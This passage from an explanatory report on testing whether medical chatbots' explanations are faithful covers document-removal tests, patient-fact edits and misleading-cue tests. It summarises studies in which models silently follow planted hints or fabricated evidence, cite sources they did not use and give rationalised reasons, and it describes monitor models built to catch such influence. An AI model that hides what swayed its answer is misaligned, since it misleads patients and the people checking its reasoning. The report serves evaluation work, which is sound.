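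Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, use a rule that takes less computation. If the model gives the answer that a document points to, they remove the document, run the model four times and count how often the same answer comes back. They classify the document as influential if the answer comes back at most once, and as not influential if it comes back three or four times. If it comes back twice, the result is inconclusive.

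If the recommendation stays the same after a document is removed, that does not prove the model did not use the document. Trials A, B and C all favour the supplement, so the model might recommend it given any one of them. This is called overdetermination, where several reasons are each sufficient, so removing any one changes nothing. The tester can remove all three together, but the recommendation may still stay the same because the model may also have learned the result in training.

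### Altering the document

Changing what a document reports gets around part of this problem, because the document and the model's memory then give different answers. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false fact, and had answered from memory if it gave the original.

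Across six small open-weight models, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of testable claims came from the model's memory. The four larger models still cited sources for 89 to 100 per cent of those claims. Automated support checkers did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from memory, and methods that remove passages did only slightly better.

Their experience also shows how to make such edits properly:

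- Change the fact everywhere. At first they left it in the titles of the passages, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory.
- Keep the false version believable. For one model the rate was 4.6 per cent when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3 per cent when they moved them by 120 to 200 years.
- Read the answers. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model reported the false date, gave the true one as well and wrote that the source seemed wrong.

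The tester could change "fell asleep 14 minutes sooner" to "fell asleep no sooner" in trial A, and make the same change in B and C. If the chatbot still recommends the supplement and cites these trials for a benefit, the citations are neither correct nor faithful. But a model isn't always wrong to disregard altered evidence. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes tests that replace the treatment in real trial evidence with other things, including toxic ones. A model shouldn't recommend a poison because a document reported good results for it. Testers should therefore use believable changes and keep the altered documents away from real patients.

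Chen, Zhang and Cai ran a medical version of the test on two models. They had trained one by rewarding only correct answers, and the other by rewarding correct answers whose claims were supported by the cited evidence. Both scored about 75 per cent on medical exam questions. When the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones, the first model lost 5 points and the second lost 17. The first model depended much less on its sources, which the exam scores alone would not have shown. The second model's weakness was that it did worse than the first when the search failed.

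A source that influences an answer doesn't always improve it. Retrieval lowered most of GPT-4o's scores in Jarchow and colleagues' benchmark, and a retrieved page may contain text that somebody wrote to mislead the model. So a source that passes the removal test still needs to pass the other checks.

Asking the model which sources it relied on is simpler but unreliable. Zhou, Sang and colleagues gave a small open model passages that argued for wrong answers and asked it to name what it had relied on. Its balanced accuracy was 0.66 (guessing would score 0.50), and it often credited passages that had made no difference to its answer. After training on the results of removal tests, it scored 0.77 to 0.84.

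Most people can't remove a document from a chatbot's search results, but they can do a rough version of the test by turning off web search and pasting in the documents themselves. The man asking about rapamycin could start several new conversations and paste into half of them a summary of the large trial in which a related drug didn't reduce respiratory illness. If the answers include a promise of fewer infections just as often with the summary as without it, the trial made no measurable difference, even if the answers cite it.

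## Changing the patient's facts to see whether the stated reasons mattered

The test of removing a document and running the question again also works with facts about the patient. The favourable rapamycin summary cites the man's age, weight and high IGF-1, but not his slow response to vaccination. If the cited facts led to the advice, changing them should change the advice at least some of the time. If his vaccination response had no influence, changing it should make no difference.

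### How to run the test

A tester should start a new conversation for every run, with memory and web search turned off, and follow these steps:

1. Ask the question about 20 times, and record each recommendation and the facts it gives as reasons.
2. Ask the same question another 20 times without changing anything.
3. Remove one cited fact, or replace it with a realistic alternative, and ask 20 times again.
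4. Restore that fact and do the same with each of the others.
5. Edit some facts that the explanation did not cite.
6. Count the cited facts whose edits changed the recommendation more than the unedited reruns did.

The tester should also decide beforehand what counts as a change in the recommendation. Going from "ask your doctor about trying it" to "don't take it" is a change, but new wording for the same advice isn't.

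The unedited reruns show how much the advice varies by itself. Editing an irrelevant uncited fact, such as the man's job, shows whether the model reacts to any edit at all. Editing a relevant one can reveal a reason that the explanation left out. Suppose a tester gets these results for the rapamycin question (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the question | Runs that favour rapamycin |
|---|---|
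| Unedited | 15 of 20 |
| Unedited, second set | 14 of 20 |
| IGF-1 normal instead of high (cited) | 6 of 20 |
| Normal weight instead of overweight (cited) | 14 of 20 |
| Normal vaccination response instead of slow (not cited) | 5 of 20 |

The IGF-1 level mattered, as the explanation implied. The explanation also cited the man's weight, but this made no visible difference. His vaccination response mattered, although the explanation didn't mention it. With 20 runs each, differences of less than about 30 percentage points could easily be chance, so weight may still have a smaller effect.

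Removing a fact shows whether the model's answer depends on having it, while replacing it (a counterfactual edit) shows whether the answer depends on its value. In both cases, the fact has to change everywhere in the question. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) includes an example about a woman who takes lithium, which can harm a fetus, and has a positive pregnancy test. The edit deletes the test result and removes "through pregnancy" from an answer option, but the text still mentions that she believes she is pregnant. A model could therefore rely on her pregnancy and give the same answer as before.

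### Six models and the Causal Faithfulness Score

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, reduce the test to one number. A model answers a medical question and lists the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers remove each concept from the question in turn and ask again. The Causal Faithfulness Score is

CFS = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts).

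In their example, GPT-4o mini is given the case of a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving her heart. Her mother took lithium and has a history of alcohol misuse. Asked which finding is most likely, the model chooses low parathyroid hormone and cites five concepts: the facial defects, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic condition) and hypoparathyroidism. Removing the facial defects or the mother's substance use leaves the answer the same, but removing any one of the other three changes it. The score is therefore 3/5, or 0.6.

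However, the model inferred DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Neither is among the patient's facts in the printed case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. The answer may have changed because the model was unsure. The researchers also reworded this question three times without meaning to change its content, and one rewording also changed the answer.

The full test used 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. Across six models, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3 per cent of the time. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues call this the correctness paradox, and suggest that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and then generate plausible reasons for them.

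Another possible explanation is that models are less settled on the questions they get wrong. The researchers also ran each question ten times without edits and tried three rewordings of each, so we can compare the percentage of answers that changed in each condition:

| Model | Rerun with no edit | Reworded | Cited concept removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 4 | 10 | 23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 16 | 25 |
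| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 8 | 14 | 33 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9 | 14 | 13 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17 | 30 | 28 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27 | 51 | 28 |

OpenBioLLM scores higher than MedGemma for faithfulness in the last column, but its score is no evidence that its stated reasons mattered, because it changed its answer almost as often when nobody had edited the question. MedGemma rarely changed its answer without an edit, so its 23 per cent is more meaningful. For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept. The comparison is rough, because the columns measure change in slightly different ways and GPT-4o mini may have altered some clinical details when it wrote the rewordings.

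Instability could also produce the correctness paradox. The less consistent a model's answers to a question were, the higher its score tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.47). Bolla and colleagues conclude that a consistent model may be relying on a stable shortcut. But if a model's answers to a hard question vary anyway, some will change by chance after a removal and raise the score. Comparing the answers after each removal with answers from rerunning the same question unedited would help separate the two explanations.

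The cited reasons varied even more than the answers. Two runs of the same model on the same question shared only 3 to 14 per cent of their cited concepts, though some concepts counted as different may be the same idea in different words. A tester who records the reasons from a single run may therefore be checking reasons that wouldn't appear in another run.

### Did removing the reasons improve the answers?

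Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 MedQA questions. They adapted a method from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), which found that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Requiring quotations avoids the DiGeorge problem, because a quoted phrase must be in the question.

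Only 10 to 12 per cent of the removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which they consider likely evidence of unfaithfulness. This claim compares two rates with different denominators. The damage rate covers questions that the model first got right, and the rescue rate covers the few that it first got wrong. Multiplying each rate by its number of questions gives a different picture:

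| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at first, out of 100 | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Damage rate | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Rescue rate | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Correct answers lost in an average removal | 4.6 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Correct answers gained in an average removal | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Correct after removal, out of 100 | 90 | 78 | 84 |

Removals did more harm than good for every model, by nearly two to one for ChatGPT and nearly five to one for Claude, so overall accuracy fell slightly. The paper's text gives Claude's fall as 1 percentage point, but its table gives 8, and the table's figure fits the other results.

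A high rescue rate doesn't show much about faithfulness. A model that chose a wrong option with little confidence may choose a different one next time, even if the question hasn't been edited, and sometimes the new choice will be correct. Afolabi and colleagues don't report any reruns of the unedited questions, which would show how often this happens.

They also tested two influences that have nothing to do with the patient. In one experiment, the models first saw three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. This had little effect, as the models chose B only 1 or 2 per cent of the time when the correct answer to the next question was a different option. None of the explanations mentioned the answer's position, which is reasonable if it had no effect.

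In the other experiment, the researchers added a hint that named one option as correct. When the hint was right, accuracy rose to 99 or 100 per cent. When it was wrong, the models chose the named option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell to between 13 and 26 per cent. Only Claude mentioned the hint regularly. This experiment gives much stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations than the removals do, because the hint clearly changed the answers.

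Finally, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask for medical advice. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and a lower score is better for potential harm:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
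| Physicians: potential harm | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople trusted all three models about equally. The laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them as more accurate (correlation −0.37). The panels were small, and a length limit on Claude's answers may have lowered its completeness score. The physicians, like any reader, could judge only the text, although Afolabi and colleagues describe them as assessing faithfulness.

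### Comparing a fact's effect with its place in the explanation

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. Suppose a model recommends a drug in 90 per cent of runs, and an edit lowers this to 55 per cent. Its usual answer is still the same, but the fact clearly mattered. Matton and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of answers before and after an edit. For each fact, they calculate

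effect = Σ P<sub>edited</sub>(*y*) × ln(P<sub>edited</sub>(*y*) / P<sub>original</sub>(*y*)),

where the sum covers every possible answer *y*. If a fact has several edits, they average the results. A fall from 90 to 55 per cent gives an effect of 0.41, and a fall from 90 to 85 per cent gives only 0.01.

They then measure how often the explanations imply that each fact mattered. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its facts, between this frequency and the size of the fact's effect. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the facts with the largest effects, and negative if they mostly cite those with the smallest.

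GPT-4o lists the facts, writes the edited questions and judges which facts each explanation presents as reasons. The model under test answers each version 50 times. Since 50 answers still give a noisy estimate, Matton and colleagues fit a Bayesian hierarchical model to all the questions together, assuming that facts of the same kind, such as symptoms or test results, tend to have effects of similar size. This reduces the chance of mistaking one odd set of answers for a large effect.

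The method works best when an edit swaps one realistic value for another. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender.

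For 30 MedQA questions, however, Matton and colleagues only removed facts. They reasoned that the meaning of a small change in a clinical measurement would be hard to assess. The scores were moderate to low:

| Model | Faithfulness | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which are now old. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food and fluids, and asks how to manage her condition long term. For Claude, the fact with the largest effect was that she arrived alert and oriented (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned this. They all cited her vital signs, whose effect was only 0.07. A doctor who read them would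 not learn that Claude's advice depended on her mental state.

### When a reason mattered but removing it changes nothing

One question from Afolabi and colleagues describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. Either the hair or the blood cells would be enough to identify it among the five options, so a doctor would make the same diagnosis if one of them were removed, and would still be right to give both as reasons. The diagnosis is overdetermined, as with the three trials of the sleep supplement, and the Causal Faithfulness Score would count both reasons as unused.

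The edit to remove the infections has a different problem. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned that he had been in hospital because of them.

Exam questions often include several clues to the same answer, so low scores on these questions are weak evidence that models invent their reasons. This redundancy may also help explain why scores were lowest on easy questions. MiniMax scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, though only 23 questions counted as hard.

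A tester can avoid much of this by changing all the stated reasons at once. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes such a test for systems that match patients to clinical trials. When a system rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that none of the system's stated reasons still applied. The system should then have accepted the patient, but the decision changed in only 27 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the system and the underlying model.

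A clinician judged about 80 per cent of a sample of the edits valid. Even if no invalid edit had changed a decision, the systems would have reversed only about 33 to 81 per cent of their decisions after valid edits. If a system still rejects the patient after all its stated reasons have been removed, either it left out a reason or the stated ones didn't determine its decision. This is true even if the system had several reasons that were each sufficient.

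The same paper presents a system called VERDICT that avoids the problem in a different way. A language model translates the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical statements, and a separate program works out the decision and the smallest change that would reverse it. That change always reverses the decision the program derives from those statements. But the language model can misread the record, so VERDICT can faithfully explain a decision based on false facts about the patient.

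Changing at once all the facts that a chatbot cites can give a misleading result, because deleting most of a case would change almost anyone's advice. Testers should therefore also remove a similar number of uncited facts and compare the results. If changing the cited facts alters the advice much more than removing the uncited ones, the cited facts mattered as a group, even if no single edit showed it.

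### Do explanations help people predict a model's behaviour?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion by asking instead whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict its answers to similar cases. It should help if the explanation reveals how the model decides.

They criticise tests that change one fact at a time because such tests can miss combinations, such as a drug that is risky only for older people with weak kidneys. Generated edits can also produce impossible patients. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer cases, some of the results were medically inconsistent. So they used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features instead. Three of their seven datasets cover heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer.

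For each of 7,000 pairs, a second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once with the explanation and once without. The normalised gain is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent is a gain of 33 per cent. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. They were highest for diabetes, at 43 per cent on average. But in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five models making the predictions were wrong when given the explanation.

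This is good evidence that explanations contain useful information about a model's behaviour, but most of that information may not depend on the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These replacements produced average gains of 28 to 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations did better in every model family, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from reading any sensible argument for the answer.

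Random variation limits this test too, since nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated that the best possible gain was 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35 per cent for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

These results don't contradict the low scores on exam questions, because explanations can help people predict a model's behaviour on average even if some of them cite facts that had no effect in a particular case. The average is therefore only limited reassurance for a patient deciding on one recommendation.

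### What makes explanations more faithful?

In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used Matton and colleagues' score to compare how faithful models' explanations were under different ways of training and questioning them. On MedQA, versions trained to follow instructions scored higher than versions without that training, with the score rising from 0.08 to 0.22 for a large Llama 3 model and from 0.02 to 0.29 for a small one. Part of the gain may have come from clearer writing and steadier answers, which make the score easier to measure.

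Changing the way they asked the question had no consistent effect:

| Request | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step, with no examples | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| The same, with ten worked examples | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Answer first, then explain | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Choose which hidden facts to reveal, then answer | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Asking for the answer first gave GPT-4.1 mini its lowest score in the table and the small Llama model its highest. McMillan and colleagues used only 20 MedQA questions for these comparisons, and the intervals are very wide. The interval for GPT-4.1 mini's score of 0.17 runs from −0.11 to 0.47. The results are a reason to test each arrangement separately, but they don't show that any one is better.

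In the last request in the table, the researchers hide the important facts behind labels such as "Location", and the model has to choose which ones it needs before it answers. This is still an interesting idea because a fact that stays hidden can't influence the answer directly. But the model may not use a fact it reveals, and two of the three models were less accurate under this arrangement.

### A fact that should change the dose

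Nearly all of these tests used exam questions or yes-or-no decisions. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, found only one removal study of clinical reasoning, which used multiple-choice questions. The studies above show that their search was not exhaustive, but someone who wants to test ordinary treatment advice will usually have to build the test. The best facts to edit are those for which doctors already know how the advice should change.

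Kidney function is a good choice because many drugs depend on it. Suppose a 66-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day and asks two chatbots whether to continue. Her eGFR, an estimate of how well her kidneys filter blood, is 85. Both tell her to continue because her kidneys work well. Guidelines generally advise halving the maximum dose of metformin when eGFR is between 30 and 44, and stopping the drug below 30. A tester changes the eGFR and counts how many of 20 runs give the right advice (these results are invented):

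| eGFR in the question | Right advice | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Continue | 20 | 20 |
| 72 | Continue | 20 | 20 |
| 38 | Halve the dose | 19 | 4 |
| 24 | Stop | 20 | 9 |
| Not given | Ask for a recent result | 17 | 2 |

The original answers were equally good, and a reader could not have told them apart. Chatbot A's advice depends on kidney function in the way its explanation implies. Chatbot B often recommends the full dose whatever the eGFR is, so its reassurance about the woman's kidneys is not good evidence that it would change its advice if they got worse. The row for 72 is a control that shows whether a chatbot changes its advice whenever the number changes.

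The rest of the record has to fit the new value. Laboratories calculate eGFR from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. If the tester lowers the eGFR but leaves a normal creatinine result and a note about "healthy kidneys", the chatbot may reasonably discount the new number.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes between giving facts that support the current answer and knowing which realistic change would make another answer better. The woman can check the second ability by asking the chatbot at what eGFR it would lower her dose. If it says 45, she can start new conversations, giving her eGFR as 50 in some and 40 in others. If it recommends the full dose at both values, it can state the rule but doesn't apply it.

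## Adding a misleading cue and seeing whether the explanation admits it

Changing the patient's facts works well for checking the reasons an explanation gives, but less well for finding reasons it leaves out, because the tester has to guess which unmentioned fact mattered. In a cue test, the tester avoids this guesswork by adding a statement that points to a wrong answer and checking whether the model's answers move towards it. If they do, the tester knows that the statement influenced them, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete, even if its other reasons are sensible.

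The steps are:

1. Run the question about 20 times without the cue, and count how often each answer comes up.
2. Add one sentence in favour of a wrong answer, change nothing else, and run the question another 20 times.
3. Compare how often the wrong answer comes up in the two sets.
4. Among the runs that gave the wrong answer after the cue, count how many reasoning traces mention the cue.
5. Do the same for the visible responses.

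The cue should favour a wrong answer, because a model that gives the right one may have worked it out without the cue. Even then, the cue may not be the cause of every wrong answer. If the model chooses the wrong answer in 60 per cent of runs with the cue and 10 per cent of runs without it, the cue accounts for roughly 50 of every 60 wrong answers in the runs with the cue. The model would probably have given the other 10 anyway, so its explanations for those did not need to mention the cue.

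### Disclosure rates since 2025

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic made this test well known in 2025 with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints, such as a professor's opinion, to general exam questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a hint, its trace mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

Rates are higher in newer tests. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models. On average, 69.7 per cent of traces mentioned the hint that the model had followed, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But DeepSeek-R1, one of the 12, scored 74.8 per cent, nearly double its earlier figure, so much of the apparent progress may come from different questions, hints or judges.

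A high rate of acknowledging hints in traces doesn't help someone who sees only the response. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and responses separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4 per cent of the 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint, only the trace contained such words. Both contained them in 32.4 per cent of cases, and neither in 11.8 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest rate of acknowledgement in traces, omitted the hint from its response in at least 92.5 per cent of cases. Searching for words is crude, since "source" or "pattern" can appear for other reasons and the search can miss paraphrases, but these errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

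### Fabricated evidence against a bare assertion

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, checked both the trace and the response, whereas earlier medical studies, including the hint experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, checked only one of them. They used 8,627 multiple-choice questions from MedMisBench, a benchmark that pairs each question with a fabricated clinical claim supporting a particular wrong option. For each question they also wrote a second cue that named the same option without giving a reason, such as "The correct answer is D."

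They tested GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters (R1-14B). The table shows how often each model chose the false option:

| Model | No cue | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12% | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 21% | 49% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 78 per cent to 65 per cent with the fabricated evidence and to 44 per cent with the assertion. Random variation explains little of this kind of change. On 444 questions that R1-14B first got right, it chose the false option in only 5 per cent of reruns without a cue, compared with 69 per cent after the fabricated evidence and 86 per cent after the assertion.

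Oddly, an unsupported assertion changed more answers than a clinical claim did. The exam format may be one reason, because "The correct answer is D" looks like part of an answer key. Ordinary health questions don't have lettered options, so the difference may be smaller for them.

The cue's effect also depended on its supposed source. Some cues had no stated source, some cited an authority such as a clinical guideline, and others reported what the patient believed. With GPT-5.4, a bare assertion raised the share of false answers by 71 percentage points when it cited an authority, 53 points when it gave no source and 4 points when it reported the patient's belief. The three groups contained different questions, so the source may not account for the whole difference.

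*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that answer questions about medical images, keeping the text identical and changing only the label that named its source. MedGemma changed its answer slightly more often when the label named a senior radiologist than when it named a medical student. LLaVA-Med showed no detectable difference. A tester should therefore try several sources on the model being tested.

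### When silence means the model followed the cue

To measure disclosure, Linzmayer and Elhadad used 1,153 questions whose cues had no stated source. GPT-4.1 judged whether each trace and response mentioned the cue, and it agreed with a human on 97 of 100 sampled cases. The cue was missing from 2 to 19 per cent of traces and 10 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the model and the cue. The trace figures cover only the two open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.4's traces.

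| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated evidence:** responses that don't mention it | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Share of these that chose the false option | 9% | 15% | 2% |
| **Bare assertion:** responses that don't mention it | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Share of these that chose the false option | 88% | 72% | 61% |

After fabricated evidence, a silent response had usually resisted the cue. After a bare assertion, it had usually followed it. For GPT-5.4, the share of all responses that silently followed the assertion was

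0.87 × 0.61 ≈ 53 per cent,

compared with about 1 per cent for the fabricated evidence (0.52 × 0.02).

This is probably because fabricated evidence gives the model a reason it can cite. A response that relies on a false claim about the liver will usually repeat the claim, while one that rejects it can leave it out. An assertion gives no reason, so a model that follows it has to find its own medical reasons for the wrong option, and the response then looks like any other.

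The results for fabricated evidence can overstate how often responses disclosed where the evidence came from, because the judge counted a response as mentioning the evidence even if it repeated the false claim as the model's own knowledge. A reader of such a response would see the claim but wouldn't learn that it came from a document or another person.

### Finding where the cue enters the reasoning

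Some traces reach the false option without ever mentioning the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad used transplant resampling, a method from earlier research on reasoning traces, to find out where the cue affected them:

1. Take a trace that ends in the false option and never mentions the cue.
2. Cut it after the fourth sentence, and attach this opening to the same question without the cue.
3. Have the model complete the reasoning 30 times, and count how often it chooses the false option.
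4. Repeat with a cut after the eighth sentence, the twelfth and so on.

The question no longer contains the cue, so any increase in how often the false option is chosen must come from the transplanted sentences. The cut at which that option makes up half of the answers shows roughly when the cue's influence has taken hold.

Linzmayer and Elhadad did this for 40 traces from R1-14B, 20 for each kind of cue. The false option typically reached half of the answers about 35 per cent of the way through the trace with fabricated evidence, and 72 per cent of the way through with a bare assertion. The evidence seems to change how the model interprets the case, while the assertion mainly affects the conclusion. But they didn't run the same procedure on traces from questions without a cue, so it's possible that R1-14B commits to many of its answers late even without an assertion.

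The test shows that a cue can influence a trace that never mentions it. Searching a trace for the seller's name or the words "I was told" will miss such cases.

### Using a second model to catch the influence

A hospital can't run transplants on every answer, but it could have another model read them. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave GPT-4.1 mini the original question and either the trace or the response. It scored how likely it was that something outside the case had influenced the answer. They then set the threshold so that it flagged 5 per cent of clean answers, and counted how many of the corrupted answers it caught:

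| Text that the second model read | No guidance | With a list of warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b trace | 46% | 78% |
| R1-14B trace | 18% | 41% |
| R1-14B response | 18% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b response | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 response | 11% | 19% |

One warning sign was deferring to an authority that the case doesn't mention. Linzmayer and Elhadad partly developed the list from the same data, so 78 per cent is probably too optimistic for new cases.

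Even that rate would produce many false alarms if corrupted answers were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are corrupted. The second model would catch about 16 of them by reading the traces, but it would also flag 49 clean answers. With GPT-5.4's responses, it would catch about 4 and also flag 49 clean answers. A stricter threshold that flags 1 per cent of clean answers still caught 65 per cent of corrupted ones from the gpt-oss-120b traces. In this example, it would catch 13 corrupted answers and flag about 10 clean ones.

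### MedOmni-45° and chest X-rays

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MedOmni-45°*, combine accuracy, resistance to hints and disclosure in one chart. They added seven kinds of hint to 1,804 medical questions, each in two versions that favoured different options, and collected about 189,000 responses from seven models. The chart has accuracy without hints on one axis and a safety score on the other. The safety score is a weighted sum of two measures:

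- Anti-sycophancy is 1 minus the share of hinted runs in which the model switches to the hinted option.
- Chain-of-thought faithfulness is the share of those switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

A model on the 45° line has equal safety and accuracy scores. None of the seven models reached it. QwQ-32B came closest at 43.81°, so its safety score was about 96 per cent of its accuracy score (tan 43.81° ≈ 0.96).

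The angle is a poor way to choose a model because it measures only the balance between accuracy and safety, so a model that scored 40 for both would get a perfect 45°. The separate scores are more useful. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 82.8 per cent, but its reasoning mentioned only about 20 to 30 per cent of the hints it followed. QwQ-32B was less accurate, at 78.2 per cent, but its reasoning mentioned up to 84 per cent.

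Guideline-based hints did little harm in this study, but authority cues had the largest effect on GPT-5.4 in Linzmayer and Elhadad's. The two studies used different models and wording, so a model that resists one guideline hint may still follow another.

*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about chest X-rays. According to Bhowal and colleagues, the cues were a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a box drawn on the image. The proprietary models scored 25.0 per cent for attributing their answers to what had influenced them, and the open-source models scored 1.4 per cent. The automated attribution scores agreed fairly well with four radiologists' scores (rank correlation 0.67).

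Moll and colleagues also found that explanations that acknowledged a cue were not necessarily grounded in the image. For example, a model could say it relied on the fake radiologist and still describe a shadow that isn't there. Admitting the cue makes an explanation more faithful but doesn't justify the recommendation.

### Does an unmentioned cue make the reasoning unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete, and that the reasoning it does contain may still have produced the answer. A short explanation has to leave things out, as Jacovi and Goldberg also noted.

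They support this in two main ways. First, they gave models a question without the hint, along with a trace that the hint had influenced but which never mentioned it. The hinted answer became more likely, as in the transplant test, so the trace itself contributed to the answer. Second, they sampled many traces for the same question. With a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent. The chance stayed below 50 per cent for the two other small models they tested, and taking more samples barely raised it when the hint was in hidden metadata.

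The main experiment by Bhowal and colleagues also suggests that a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They changed one detail in a model's own reasoning about an image, such as "left" to "right", and had the model continue from there. The answer followed the change 73.5 per cent of the time for LLaVA-Med and 61.6 per cent for MedGemma.

The objection is right that silence doesn't prove the rest of the trace is fiction. But the result with 16 samples is less reassuring than it sounds. If each trace had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be

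1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.89.

A patient gets one explanation, and it would omit the cue 87 per cent of the time. Someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know what tipped the recommendation, so an explanation that leaves this out isn't faithful in the way that matters to them. The omission is much less serious if the cue moved the answer by only a few percentage points, so a tester should report the size of the shift alongside the disclosure rate.

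### A seller's page about a sleep supplement

The same test works on the kind of cue that a health chatbot is likely to meet. Suppose a chatbot with web search answers questions about the invented herbal supplement whose six trials show that people fall asleep less than two minutes sooner on average. A tester gives it a fair summary of these trials and one page from a company that sells the supplement. The page comes in three versions. One lists only prices and delivery times, another describes an invented study in which people fell asleep 25 minutes sooner, and the third states that sleep experts recommend the product but gives no reason. The tester runs each version 20 times (these results are invented too):

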